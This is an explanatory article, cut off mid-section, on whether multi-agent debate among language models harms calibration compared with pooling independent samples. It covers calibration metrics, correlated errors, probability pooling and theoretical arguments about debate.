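# Does debate among language models harm calibration compared with pooling independent samples?

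## What is being compared and how calibration is measured

A language model often gives different answers to the same question on different runs, and different models disagree with one another, so anyone who collects several answers needs a way to combine them. Independent pooling counts or averages answers from models that never see one another's work. In multi-agent debate, several models or copies of one model, called agents, read one another's answers and revise their own over one or more rounds before the answers are combined. Human groups face the same choice. In the Delphi procedure, which is decades older than language models, experts revise their estimates after seeing an anonymous summary of the others'.

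Debate and pooling both produce an answer, and both can also produce a confidence level for it. Calibration is how closely that confidence level matches how often the answers are right. A system that reports 90% confidence in its answers but is right 60% of the time is badly calibrated. Whether debate harms calibration relative to pooling depends on which confidence level we use, which baseline we compare debate with, and what we count as harm.

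### From several answers to one

The standard form of independent pooling is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) described in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The method prompts a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. It runs the same prompt many times (40 in the paper's main experiments), with some randomness in the choice of words so that the reasoning varies between runs. It then discards the reasoning and keeps the most frequent final answer.

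In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip has a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at every step, the model put the stops 40 miles apart. Two sampled runs did the arithmetic in different orders and both reached the correct answer, 25. The method assumes that sound reasoning reaches the same answer more often than mistakes do. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model assigned nearly the same probability to right and wrong solutions, so agreement among the runs helped identify correct answers in a way those probabilities did not. Weighting each vote by the model's probability for that output made almost no difference to accuracy (74.1%).

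The usual debate procedure comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Each agent first answers alone. A program then pastes the other agents' full responses into each agent's prompt and asks for an updated answer. This exchange can repeat. In the paper's example, two agents calculate the number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra error and answered 225, while the other correctly calculated 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. After the first exchange, the first agent changed its answer to 560, which was still wrong, and after the second it changed it to 595. Most of the paper's experiments used three agents and two rounds, counting the independent answers as the first round.

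If the agents still disagree at the end, most later work takes a majority vote, as Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) do in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. The wording of the prompt also varies a lot. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), each agent sees its own previous response and shortened versions of its peers' responses, and is told to verify the peer answers before answering again. A judge model breaks ties. Du and colleagues found that prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Because "debate" covers a range of procedures, a result about one may not hold for another. Judged debate is a separate procedure in which models argue for opposing answers and a separate judge decides.

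In every ordinary debate, the first round produces a small pool of independent answers. Counting those answers without running further rounds is self-consistency with one sample per agent.

### Three numbers for confidence

Vote share is the fraction of agents or samples that give the most frequent answer. If seven of ten samples answer 25 miles, the vote share is 0.7. Wang and colleagues found that vote share correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. Vote share is a coarse measure of confidence in small panels, since three agents can produce only 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

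Stated confidence is a probability or score that a model reports for its own answer. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) measured it by asking each model three times to rate its certainty after answering, then averaging the ratings. Stated confidence may not rise and fall with vote share. Du and colleagues noticed that copies of a model tended to give different answers where the model was uncertain, but each copy reported high confidence in its own answer when asked directly.

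The third number is a pooled probability. Each agent supplies a probability, for an answer or for some future event, and a formula merges them. The simplest formula is the average, so two agents at 0.8 give 0.8. Another adds up log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), on the view that two agents who agree are two pieces of evidence:

pooled p = p₁p₂ / (p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

Adding the log-odds of two agents at 0.8 gives a combined probability of 0.64 / 0.68, or 0.94. This is right only if the agents err independently, and agents that have read each other's reasoning can hardly be expected to. Elahi and colleagues fitted a discount factor for shared evidence in two-agent debates and got a median of 0.65, meaning that the combined log-odds should be reduced to about two thirds of their original value. In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.86.

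### Scoring a confidence

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

Pr(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p.

Of 100 answers given at 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this at every possible p with finitely many answers, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts N answers into groups of similar confidence and averages the gaps:

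ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − mean confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in group m. Zero is perfect. The absolute value discards direction, which is why *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for recent models, also reports the plain average of confidence minus correctness; a positive value means overconfidence. The grouping is a choice too. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten equal-width groups and warns that results are sensitive to the number, and Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note that such choices can change which method comes out ahead.

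ECE has a worse problem. A model that attaches its average accuracy to every answer gets a perfect ECE and tells the user nothing about which answers to doubt, as *CALIBER* (2026) points out in arguing for other measures alongside it. One of those is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between each confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

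A lower Brier score is better. The score depends on both calibration and discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the confidence scale. Two other metrics depend only on discrimination. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half; 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The second metric is the accuracy of the answers left after dropping the least confident ones. Elahi and colleagues compute this accuracy at every cut-off and take the area under the resulting curve (AUARC).

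In an invented example, a panel of ten samples answers ten questions, and the most frequent answer is right on six of them.

| Vote share | Questions | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 1.24 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.20. In the middle row, the right answer at 0.8 adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the Brier sum and the wrong one adds 0.8² = 0.64, for a total of 0.68. Summing all the rows and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.192. The six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher vote share in 19 pairs, the two tie in 4, and the wrong answer has the higher share in 1. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (19 + 2) / 24 = 0.875. Dropping the four questions with a vote share of 0.6 leaves six, of which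 five are right, so accuracy rises from 60% to 83%.

### Two ways to harm calibration

The Brier score splits into three parts, a result that Allan Murphy published in 1973 and that weather forecasters have used ever since. Write pₖ for each distinct confidence value, aₖ for the accuracy of the nₖ answers that received it, and a for accuracy overall. In the form given by Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*:

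Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)²

uncertainty = a(1 − a)

Reliability measures how far the confidence values lie from the accuracies they should match, so despite its name, lower values are better. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between the groups. It is therefore a measure of discrimination, and higher values are better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right. In the example, reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty is 0.067 − 0.115 + 0.240, which gives the original 0.192.

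Recalibration adjusts confidences afterwards, using a rule fitted on questions with known answers. The crudest rule replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence. Here 1.0 stays the same, 0.8 becomes 0.5, and 0.6 becomes 0.25. The Brier score falls by 0.067, to 0.125. This drop equals the reliability term, and Siegert proves that the two are equal in general. Resolution does not change. Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, say that statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution.

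Suppose the ten samples are replaced by ten agents who debate and, for simplicity, that no majority answer changes. In debate A, some dissenters join the majority, which raises vote shares of 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.8 and 0.9. In debate B, every dissenter joins the majority, so the vote is unanimous on all ten questions.

| | Pooling | Debate A | Debate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
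| ECE | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Brier score | 0.192 | 0.278 | 0.400 |
| Reliability (error) | 0.067 | 0.153 | 0.160 |
| Resolution | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| ECE after recalibration | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score after recalibration | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.240 |

Both debates appear to harm calibration when measured by ECE, and their reliability terms are nearly equal. Debate A has only stretched the confidence scale. The doubtful questions still have the lowest vote shares, so recalibration recovers everything that pooling offered. Debate B leaves all ten answers with the same confidence, so no rule based on confidence can separate the four wrong answers from the six right ones. The best available correction is to assign 0.6 to every answer, which brings ECE to zero but leaves a Brier score almost twice that of recalibrated pooling. "Debate harms calibration" can therefore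 mean either that the scale is off or that the information about which answers to doubt is lost, and readers cannot tell which from a study that reports only ECE.

Fitting the correction on the same ten questions makes it look better than it is. In practice, one fits it on separate questions and uses a smoother rule. Guo and colleagues compare several correction methods. Histogram binning is the crude replacement just described. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. Platt scaling fits a two-parameter curve to the model's raw scores. Temperature scaling, often the most effective in their tests, uses a single parameter to make all confidences more or less extreme together. In a yes-or-no setting, it preserves the order of the confidences. However, it cannot change a vote share of exactly 1, because the log-odds are infinite and remain so when divided by a constant.

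Elahi and colleagues found that in real debates the scale of confidences can change while their ranking barely does. For one of their methods of combining confidences, the discount described earlier cut ECE from 0.100 to 0.055 but changed AUARC by at most 0.0015. This is a reason to compare systems both before and after rescaling, as they do. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) did the same for image classifiers, on the grounds that differences in scale can hide other trends.

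A wrong scale can still do harm. Recalibration needs questions with known answers, drawn from the same population as the questions that matter, and someone using a panel on a new kind of problem may have none. That person has to trust the raw number, so debate A leaves them worse off.

When the outcome is whether a system's own answer is right, the system's accuracy also changes the uncertainty term in its Brier score. The term is 0.24 at 60% accuracy and 0.09 at 90%. A debate that corrects many answers can therefore get a better Brier score even if its confidence is less informative. Forecasts of the same future events avoid this problem because the uncertainty term is the same for every system.

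### What a fair comparison holds equal

Early claims for debate often rested on a comparison with one answer from one model. Such a comparison cannot show that debate beats pooling, because a debate also draws several answers, and several answers beat one without any discussion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, a proposal for how to evaluate multi-agent systems, separates the two effects with simple arithmetic:

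debate − single answer = (debate − pool) + (pool − single answer)

In earlier experiments by Choi and colleagues on fourteen pairings of model and benchmark, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, five agents after debate 71.5%, and a plain vote over five samples 74.7%. Debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but about 3 points lower than the vote. This pattern recurs often enough on accuracy to make a single answer a useless baseline for comparing debate with pooling. The same is true for confidence, because a single answer has no vote share, so any agreement signal from a debate will look like an improvement.

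The pool should use the same models as the debate, in the same proportions. Otherwise, the effect of a stronger model on one side could be mistaken for an effect of discussion. For mixed panels, Ferreira and colleagues compared each debating team with a pool of independent samples from the same models. Sampling settings should also match. *When Debate Helps* runs self-consistency and its basic debate at the same temperature, which controls how random the sampling is.

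Matching the amount of computation is harder than it sounds. Three agents over three rounds generate nine responses, so Ferreira and colleagues set them against nine independent samples. The two sides then wrote about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), since agents have to reread one another. The same tokens would have paid for roughly thirty samples. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the token-equal number of samples when K agents debate for T rounds and read only the previous round:

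k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

where r is the share of a single sample's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. With K = 3, T = 3 and r = 0.5, k is 15. Exact equality on every resource is out of reach, and *PACE* settles for a rule about direction: credit debate with a gain only against a pool that used at least as much, and deny it one if a pool that used no more did as well.

Using vote share as the confidence measure adds a complication, because nine independent samples give a share in ninths, while three debaters who generate nine responses between them give one in thirds. Agreement can become a better confidence signal as the number of samples grows. In one setting in *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the paper's version of the Brier score fell from 0.123 with five samples to 0.112 with ten and 0.105 with twenty, though not every setting improved. A careful study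 would compare the methods at equal computation and again at equal panel size, since the first gives the pool a finer-grained vote share and the second gives the debate more computation.

A fair comparison also requires debate and voting to use the same information. If every agent reads the same prompt, their messages cannot add evidence about the answer, though they may help a model use the evidence it has. If each agent holds a different document, discussion can combine their evidence in a way that voting cannot. *PACE* gives an extreme example in which three agents each see one coin flip and must say whether the total number of heads is odd. Knowing one or two flips leaves the chance at 50%, while knowing all three settles the answer. Agents who each know only one flip have to guess, so a failed vote among them would not be evidence about how debate performs when all agents have the same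 information.

Debaters also get a second look at the problem, which might help or hurt even if they read no one else's answers. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) isolates this effect by having agents revise in private. On a hard set of arithmetic problems, a Ministral model that revised alone reached 48.3% accuracy by round three. The same model in debate reached 20.7% and used more than twice as many tokens. Technical faults can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that long debate transcripts had been silently overflowing the models' input limit, and fixing that alone turned a 1.8-point deficit for debate into a tie.

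Finally, a fair comparison measures confidence the same way for debate and pooling, whether by vote share, stated confidence or pooled forecast. If a study uses vote share for the pool and stated confidence for a debater, debate could look worse calibrated merely because models overstate their certainty when asked.

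## How independent samples yield a confidence and where it errs

The mathematical case for pooling answers dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet proved what is now called the jury theorem. If jurors answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, a majority vote is right more often than any single juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. With jurors who are right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%. The majority is wrong only if more than half the jurors err on the same question, which is unlikely in a large jury when their errors are independent. If each juror is right less than half the time, the majority becomes less accurate as the jury grows.

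Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, traces much of the appeal of language-model panels to this theorem. Open questions, such as arithmetic problems, suit pooling even better than yes-or-no questions, because the right answer needs only more votes than any single wrong answer, not a majority.

The theorem concerns how often the vote is right. It gives no reason to read the vote share as a probability.

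### Two panels

Panel A has five agents and two options. Each agent is right 60% of the time, independently of the others, and all questions are equally hard. The majority is right 68.3% of the time, and its average vote share is 70.2%. The ECE is about 0.02, so vote share looks like an excellent confidence measure.

That is a coincidence of the numbers chosen. When independent agents of accuracy p split on a two-option question, each vote for one side cancels a vote for the other, and only the margin m matters:

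Pr(majority is right) = pᵐ / (pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ)

If five agents are each right 60% of the time, a 3–2 vote is right 60% of the time, a 4–1 vote 77% and a unanimous vote 88%. These figures happen to lie near the vote shares of 60%, 80% and 100%. If the agents are each right 80% of the time, a 3–2 vote is right 80% of the time and a 4–1 vote 98%, but the vote shares are still 60% and 80% because they don't account for the agents' accuracy.

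Panel B has ten sampled answers to an open question. Each is right half the time, and no two wrong answers are the same. Any answer that appears twice must therefore be right, so the most frequent answer is right whenever at least two samples are right, which happens 98.9% of the time. Yet its average vote share is only about 50%, and the ECE is 0.49. Discarding every answer with a vote share below 0.6 would remove more than half of the answers, even though nearly all of them are right.

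Drawing more samples does not fix this. As samples accumulate, the vote share on a question approaches how often the model gives its most common answer. A thousand samples estimate that frequency more precisely than ten, but it still needs recalibration to become a probability that the answer is right.

### Shared misconceptions

Panel B's vote share is too low because its wrong answers are spread across different options. The vote share is too high when wrong answers concentrate on one option. For example, five agents might again average 60% accuracy and answer separately, but face two kinds of questions. On half of the questions, each agent is right 90% of the time. On the other half, each agent picks the same tempting wrong option 70% of the time and the right one 30% of the time.

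| | Panel A: right 60% on every question | Right 80% on every question | Right 90% on half, 30% on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a 3–2 vote (share 0.6) | 60% | 80% | 39% |
| Accuracy of a 4–1 vote (share 0.8) | 77% | 98% | 50% |
| Accuracy of a 5–0 vote (share 1.0) | 88% | 99.9% | 78% |
| Accuracy of all votes | 68.3% | 94.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean vote share | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ECE | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.25 |

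The last two columns have almost the same mean vote share, though one panel is right 94% of the time and the other 58%. In the panel with the misconception, voting is also less accurate than asking one agent. On the tempting questions, a single agent is right 30% of the time, a majority vote of five agents 16%, and a majority vote of eleven 8%. Bay and Yearick (2026) call this limit the modal ceiling in *When More Sampling Hurts*. With enough samples, a vote is right on exactly those questions where the model's most common answer is right. On the other questions, adding samples makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

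The usual summary of shared errors comes from survey sampling. People in one household tend to answer alike, so ten of them tell a pollster less than ten strangers would. If n answers have an average error correlation of r, they estimate accuracy as precisely as this many independent ones:

effective number of samples = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Bay and Yearick derive the formula for repeated samples from the variance of the number of right answers. Each of the n samples is right with probability s and contributes a variance of s(1 − s). Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs adds a covariance of r × s(1 − s), where r is the correlation between two samples. The total variance is ns(1 − s) × [1 + (n − 1)r]. Independent samples would have a variance of only ns(1 − s), so dividing n by the factor in brackets gives the effective number of independent samples. Ten samples at r = 0.35 count as 10 / 4.15,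 or about 2.4. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which here is about 2.9, however many samples one draws.

Separate runs of one model cannot influence one another, but their errors still correlate because some questions are harder than others. If θ is the model's success rate on a question, then the correlation r is the variance of θ across questions divided by s(1 − s). In the panel with the misconception, θ is 0.9 or 0.3 and its variance is 0.09, so r is 0.09 / 0.24 = 0.375 and the five agents count as two independent ones.

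The effective number describes how precisely a set of answers measures average accuracy, but it does not predict how a vote will turn out. If the success rates on the two kinds of question were 0.95 and 0.55, errors would still correlate (r = 0.21), but a large enough vote would be right on every question, and its vote share would be far too low as a confidence. Whether vote share errs high or low depends mostly on how often the most common answer is wrong, which cannot be determined from r alone.

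### How far real models share their errors

Pooling answers from different models should help to the extent that their misconceptions differ, but models often choose the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after controlling for company and architecture. An earlier study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), found 160 questions in a set of about 12,000 that all 37 of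 its models got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong option out of nine, and on six more, 36 did. If confidence is the share of models that agree, a vote among these models would give at least 97% confidence to a wrong answer on each of those seven questions.

Kohli measured the effect of correlated errors in a panel of nine models from seven developers that judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member, while simulated panels with the same individual error patterns but independent votes were right about 94% of the time. On the 319 items where all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent voters.

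Some of those errors may be disputable, since Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer and the annotators often disagreed. But this ambiguity does not explain much of the correlation. On the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.7 independent ones. By comparison, ten human labels per item counted as 5.8 independent labels on the full set.

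Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are no less correlated. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

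Weaker models made different mistakes from frontier models, and the average correlation between the errors of a frontier model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised majority accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-company panel was far less independent but still did better, at 93.3%. Adding independent voters is worthwhile only if they are reasonably accurate, and the most accurate models now available tend to fail on the same questions.

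### Pooling probabilities

A vote share is an average in which each agent gives probability 1 to its own answer and 0 to the rest. Agents that report probabilities can convey more, but merging those probabilities requires an assumption about how much the agents' evidence overlaps.

Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each see one clue that points the right way 70% of the time. Each reports 0.7 or 0.3, and each is perfectly calibrated. If the clues are independent and both forecasters report 0.7, the event happens with probability 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. Averaging their forecasts gives 0.7, which is too low, while adding their log-odds gives the correct 0.84. If both forecasters saw the same clue, the second forecast adds no information, so the average of 0.7 is right and the log-odds sum is overconfident.

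The underconfidence of averages is a general result. Ranjan and Gneiting showed in 2010 that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts of a yes-or-no event is not calibrated, and *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) covers the problem for forecasts of quantities as well. A forecaster with only part of the evidence rightly stays close to the base rate. Someone with all the evidence could move further from it, but an average can never be more extreme than the most extreme forecast in it.

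*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) gives the size of the effect for calibrated forecasts as twice their expected disagreement. The two-clue example is consistent with this. If the averaged forecasts were calibrated, their expected Brier score would be the mean of p(1 − p), which is 0.227. Their actual score is 0.193, which is better by 0.034. The forecasters disagree 42% of the time, and each is then 0.2 from the average, so the mean squared disagreement is 0.42 × 0.04 = 0.017, half of the 0.034 difference.

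Extremizing is the standard remedy. It pushes a pooled probability away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a factor a greater than 1:

extremized p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

With a = 2, the average of 0.7 becomes 0.84, the right answer for two independent clues. With a single shared clue, a should be 1. Real cases lie between these two, and forecasters estimate a from past forecasts with known outcomes. *Combining Predictive Distributions* recommends a more flexible correction, the beta-transformed linear pool, which passes the average through a fitted curve with two parameters. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of work on combining forecasts, lists this among several nonlinear methods that researchers prefer for their better calibration.

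The case for extremizing is weaker for language models than the theorem suggests, because the theorem assumes calibrated forecasters with different information. Ten runs of one model on one prompt have the same information, and their disagreement is mostly sampling noise. Averaging removes that noise, and there is no hidden evidence to justify a more extreme number. Models are also often overconfident, and averaging offsets part of that error by making the forecast less extreme.

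Log-odds pooling has the opposite weakness. If one agent reports 0.999 and another 0.3, averaging gives 0.65 but summing the log-odds gives 0.998, so one overconfident agent can determine the result. The sum also needs a correction when the base rate is not 50%, because otherwise it counts the base rate once for every agent.

### Agreement as a confidence signal in practice

On real questions, as in the invented panels, how vote share compares with accuracy depends on whether wrong answers scatter and how often the most common answer is wrong. For example, *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) has charts in which vote share is mostly below accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions) and GSM8K, and mostly above it on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

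Vote share has nevertheless done well against other measures of confidence. In *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) drew 40 samples per question on nine reasoning datasets. For GPT-4, vote share had a Brier score of 0.119, compared with 0.181 when the model stated a percentage and 0.154 when it chose a phrase such as "likely". For LLaMA-70B, vote share scored 0.154, compared with 0.252 for the probability the model assigned to its own output. Most of the benefit came from the first few samples, and scores levelled off after 15 to 20.

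Lyu and colleagues also measured confidence by the gap in vote share between the two most frequent answers, which distinguishes a 50–50 split from a 50% answer with scattered rivals. This was slightly better than vote share for GPT-4 (0.114) and slightly worse for most open-weight models. In Panel B, the gap would be lower than the vote share, so it does not correct underconfidence.

These models are now old, and vote share is less well calibrated on harder questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analyzed 265,000 samples that graduate students had collected from the GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer had an average vote share of 0.89 but was right only 48% of the time, and the ECE was 0.41. When at least 80% of its samples agreed, their shared answer was wrong 48% of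 the time. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini had a lower average vote share (0.82), was right slightly more often (52%), and had an ECE of 0.30.

The students had not recorded exact model versions, but the same overconfidence appeared in Ding's own smaller rerun with fixed versions and in a check of Claude models on 48 of the questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average vote share of 94% but an accuracy of 58%, while the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6 was better calibrated. A few of the questions may have wrong answer keys, which would exaggerate the errors somewhat.

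Part of the agreement came from how the options were arranged rather than what they said. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority accuracy fell from 50% to 29% on 48 questions, and its majority chose the same content under every ordering on only 35% of them. Both models avoided option D whatever it contained. Fifty samples drawn with the options in the same order share that bias, which then counts as agreement in a vote. Shuffling the options between samples would turn some of this false agreement into visible disagreement.

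### Reasoning models

Today's strongest models write out long reasoning before they answer, which changes how often they err and how their errors are distributed. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, isolated the effect by running two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights and prompts the same. Each model answered each of 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times.

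With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the chance that two wrong answers to the same question matched rose from 30% to 49% on a set of competition mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. The result held when Althoubi looked only at questions that the model often got wrong both with and without reasoning, so the increase was not just due to harder questions making up more of the errors when reasoning was on.

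Reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right, and the vote could therefore be wrong, from 37% to 14%, averaged over the ten comparisons. On balance, agreement became slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the four benchmarks other than the main mathematics set, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.83 for the larger model and from 0.87 to 0.81 for the smaller one, though the direction of the change varied between benchmarks.

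Results on ECE are more favorable. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, reasoning lowered the ECE of sample agreement in all sixteen comparisons. For one small Gemma model on visual mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.52 to 0.27. But reasoning usually worsened the calibration of the probability that models assigned to the words of their answers.

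These findings are compatible. When vote share exceeds accuracy, a rise in accuracy narrows the gap and lowers ECE. The samples can still agree more closely on the wrong answers that remain, which makes those errors harder to detect. Pooled reasoning samples may therefore be better calibrated on average and still have a high vote share on wrong answers.

### Weighting the votes

When samples share a mistake, their agreement cannot reveal it, but the model's own confidence might. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) weighted each sample's vote by a confidence score. In their motivating example, a model chooses between two possible answers and is right 60% of the time. An unweighted vote needs 40 samples to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than ten are enough if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones.

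The most useful score for weighting votes was the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Across nine models and four datasets, ten votes weighted this way were as accurate as 18.6 unweighted votes. The best-calibrated score, a plain yes-or-no self-rating with an expected calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling, was the least useful for weighting.

Well-calibrated confidence may not improve a weighted vote, because calibration compares confidence across questions, while the vote compares answers to the same question. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, and always reports a confidence of 0.95 on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but all the answers to any one question get equal weight, so weighting does not change the vote. Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore paired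 right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher confidence. The best score reached 62% and the yes-or-no rating 52%, compared with 50% by chance.

Althoubi's later tests were less encouraging. Althoubi compared seven ways of weighting votes with a plain vote, across eight models and five benchmarks. None of the 280 comparisons showed a significant improvement after correction for the number of tests, and the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Althoubi could easily have missed a gain as small as the one Taubenfeld and colleagues found. With ten samples on each side, their best method raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, and they tested it on about 17,000 questions, while Althoubi used 1,171.

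## What debate does to the agents' answers

Voting and averaging leave each agent's answer unchanged. Debate lets agents change their answers, and under ideal conditions they all end up better informed. The classic results come from economics. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people who share a prior and update by Bayes' rule cannot have common knowledge that their probabilities for an event differ. In 1982 John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if two such people take turns announcing their probabilities, and each updates on what the other announces, their probabilities match after finitely many turns.

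In the earlier example of two forecasters with independent 70% clues, the first announces 0.7. The second then moves to 0.84 if their own clue points the same way, or to 0.5 if it points the other way. Both figures are calibrated. The updated forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.181, compared with 0.193 for the average of their separate forecasts and 0.210 for either forecaster alone.

Agents can agree without having shared all their evidence. In the coin-flip example from *PACE*, all three agents would announce 50%, agree at once and learn nothing. Evidence can also stay hidden when agents announce only their answers, not their probabilities. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (Shi, Hussing and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a puzzle in which Alice and Bob see alternate bits of a hidden string. In one case, Alice's first bit puts the probability of "yes" at 0.70, and Bob's bit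 lowers it to 0.55. Alice's second bit, which she can't use until she hears Bob's probability, lowers it to 0.45, so the best answer is now "no". If they announce only answers, both say "yes" and Alice never learns what Bob saw. With these weights, exchanging only answers ends on the wrong side of 50% a quarter of the time, while exchanging probabilities never does.

### What copies of one model can share

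In the usual debate, every agent is a copy of one model with the same prompt, so no agent has private evidence. Ideal Bayesian agents in that position would agree before the debate began. Copies of a language model disagree mostly because of sampling noise, which voting already reduces.

But language models are not ideal reasoners, and they may not work out everything a prompt implies. The agent that got Du and colleagues' gem problem wrong had every fact it needed. Checking a derivation is often easier than finding one. If one copy in five finds a correct derivation and the other four can recognize it, debate can recover a correct answer that would lose a vote. This is the best argument for debate among copies, and it applies to problems whose steps an agent can check, rather than to questions of plain recall, where a copy has little to offer except its answer.

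Giving agents access to evidence reduces failures much more than changing their number, roles or hierarchy. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, compared debates that differed in one design choice at a time. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of multi-step factual questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and neither did assigning roles or a hierarchy.

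### The martingale argument

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate among copies. In its model, each agent has a positive weight for each possible answer, and the chance that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. If the right answer has weight α and all the weights add up to A, the agent's belief in the right answer is p = α / A.

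In each round, the agent reads n answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight each time that answer appears. If c of the n answers are right, the new belief is

p′ = (α + c) / (A + n)

The copies start with the same weights and read the same answers, so they all have the same p, and the expected number of right answers is np. Since α = Ap, the expected new belief is

E[p′] = (Ap + np) / (A + n) = p

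A process like this, whose expected next value equals its current value, is a martingale. A single debate may shift the agents toward the right answer or away from it, but over many debates these shifts average out to zero.

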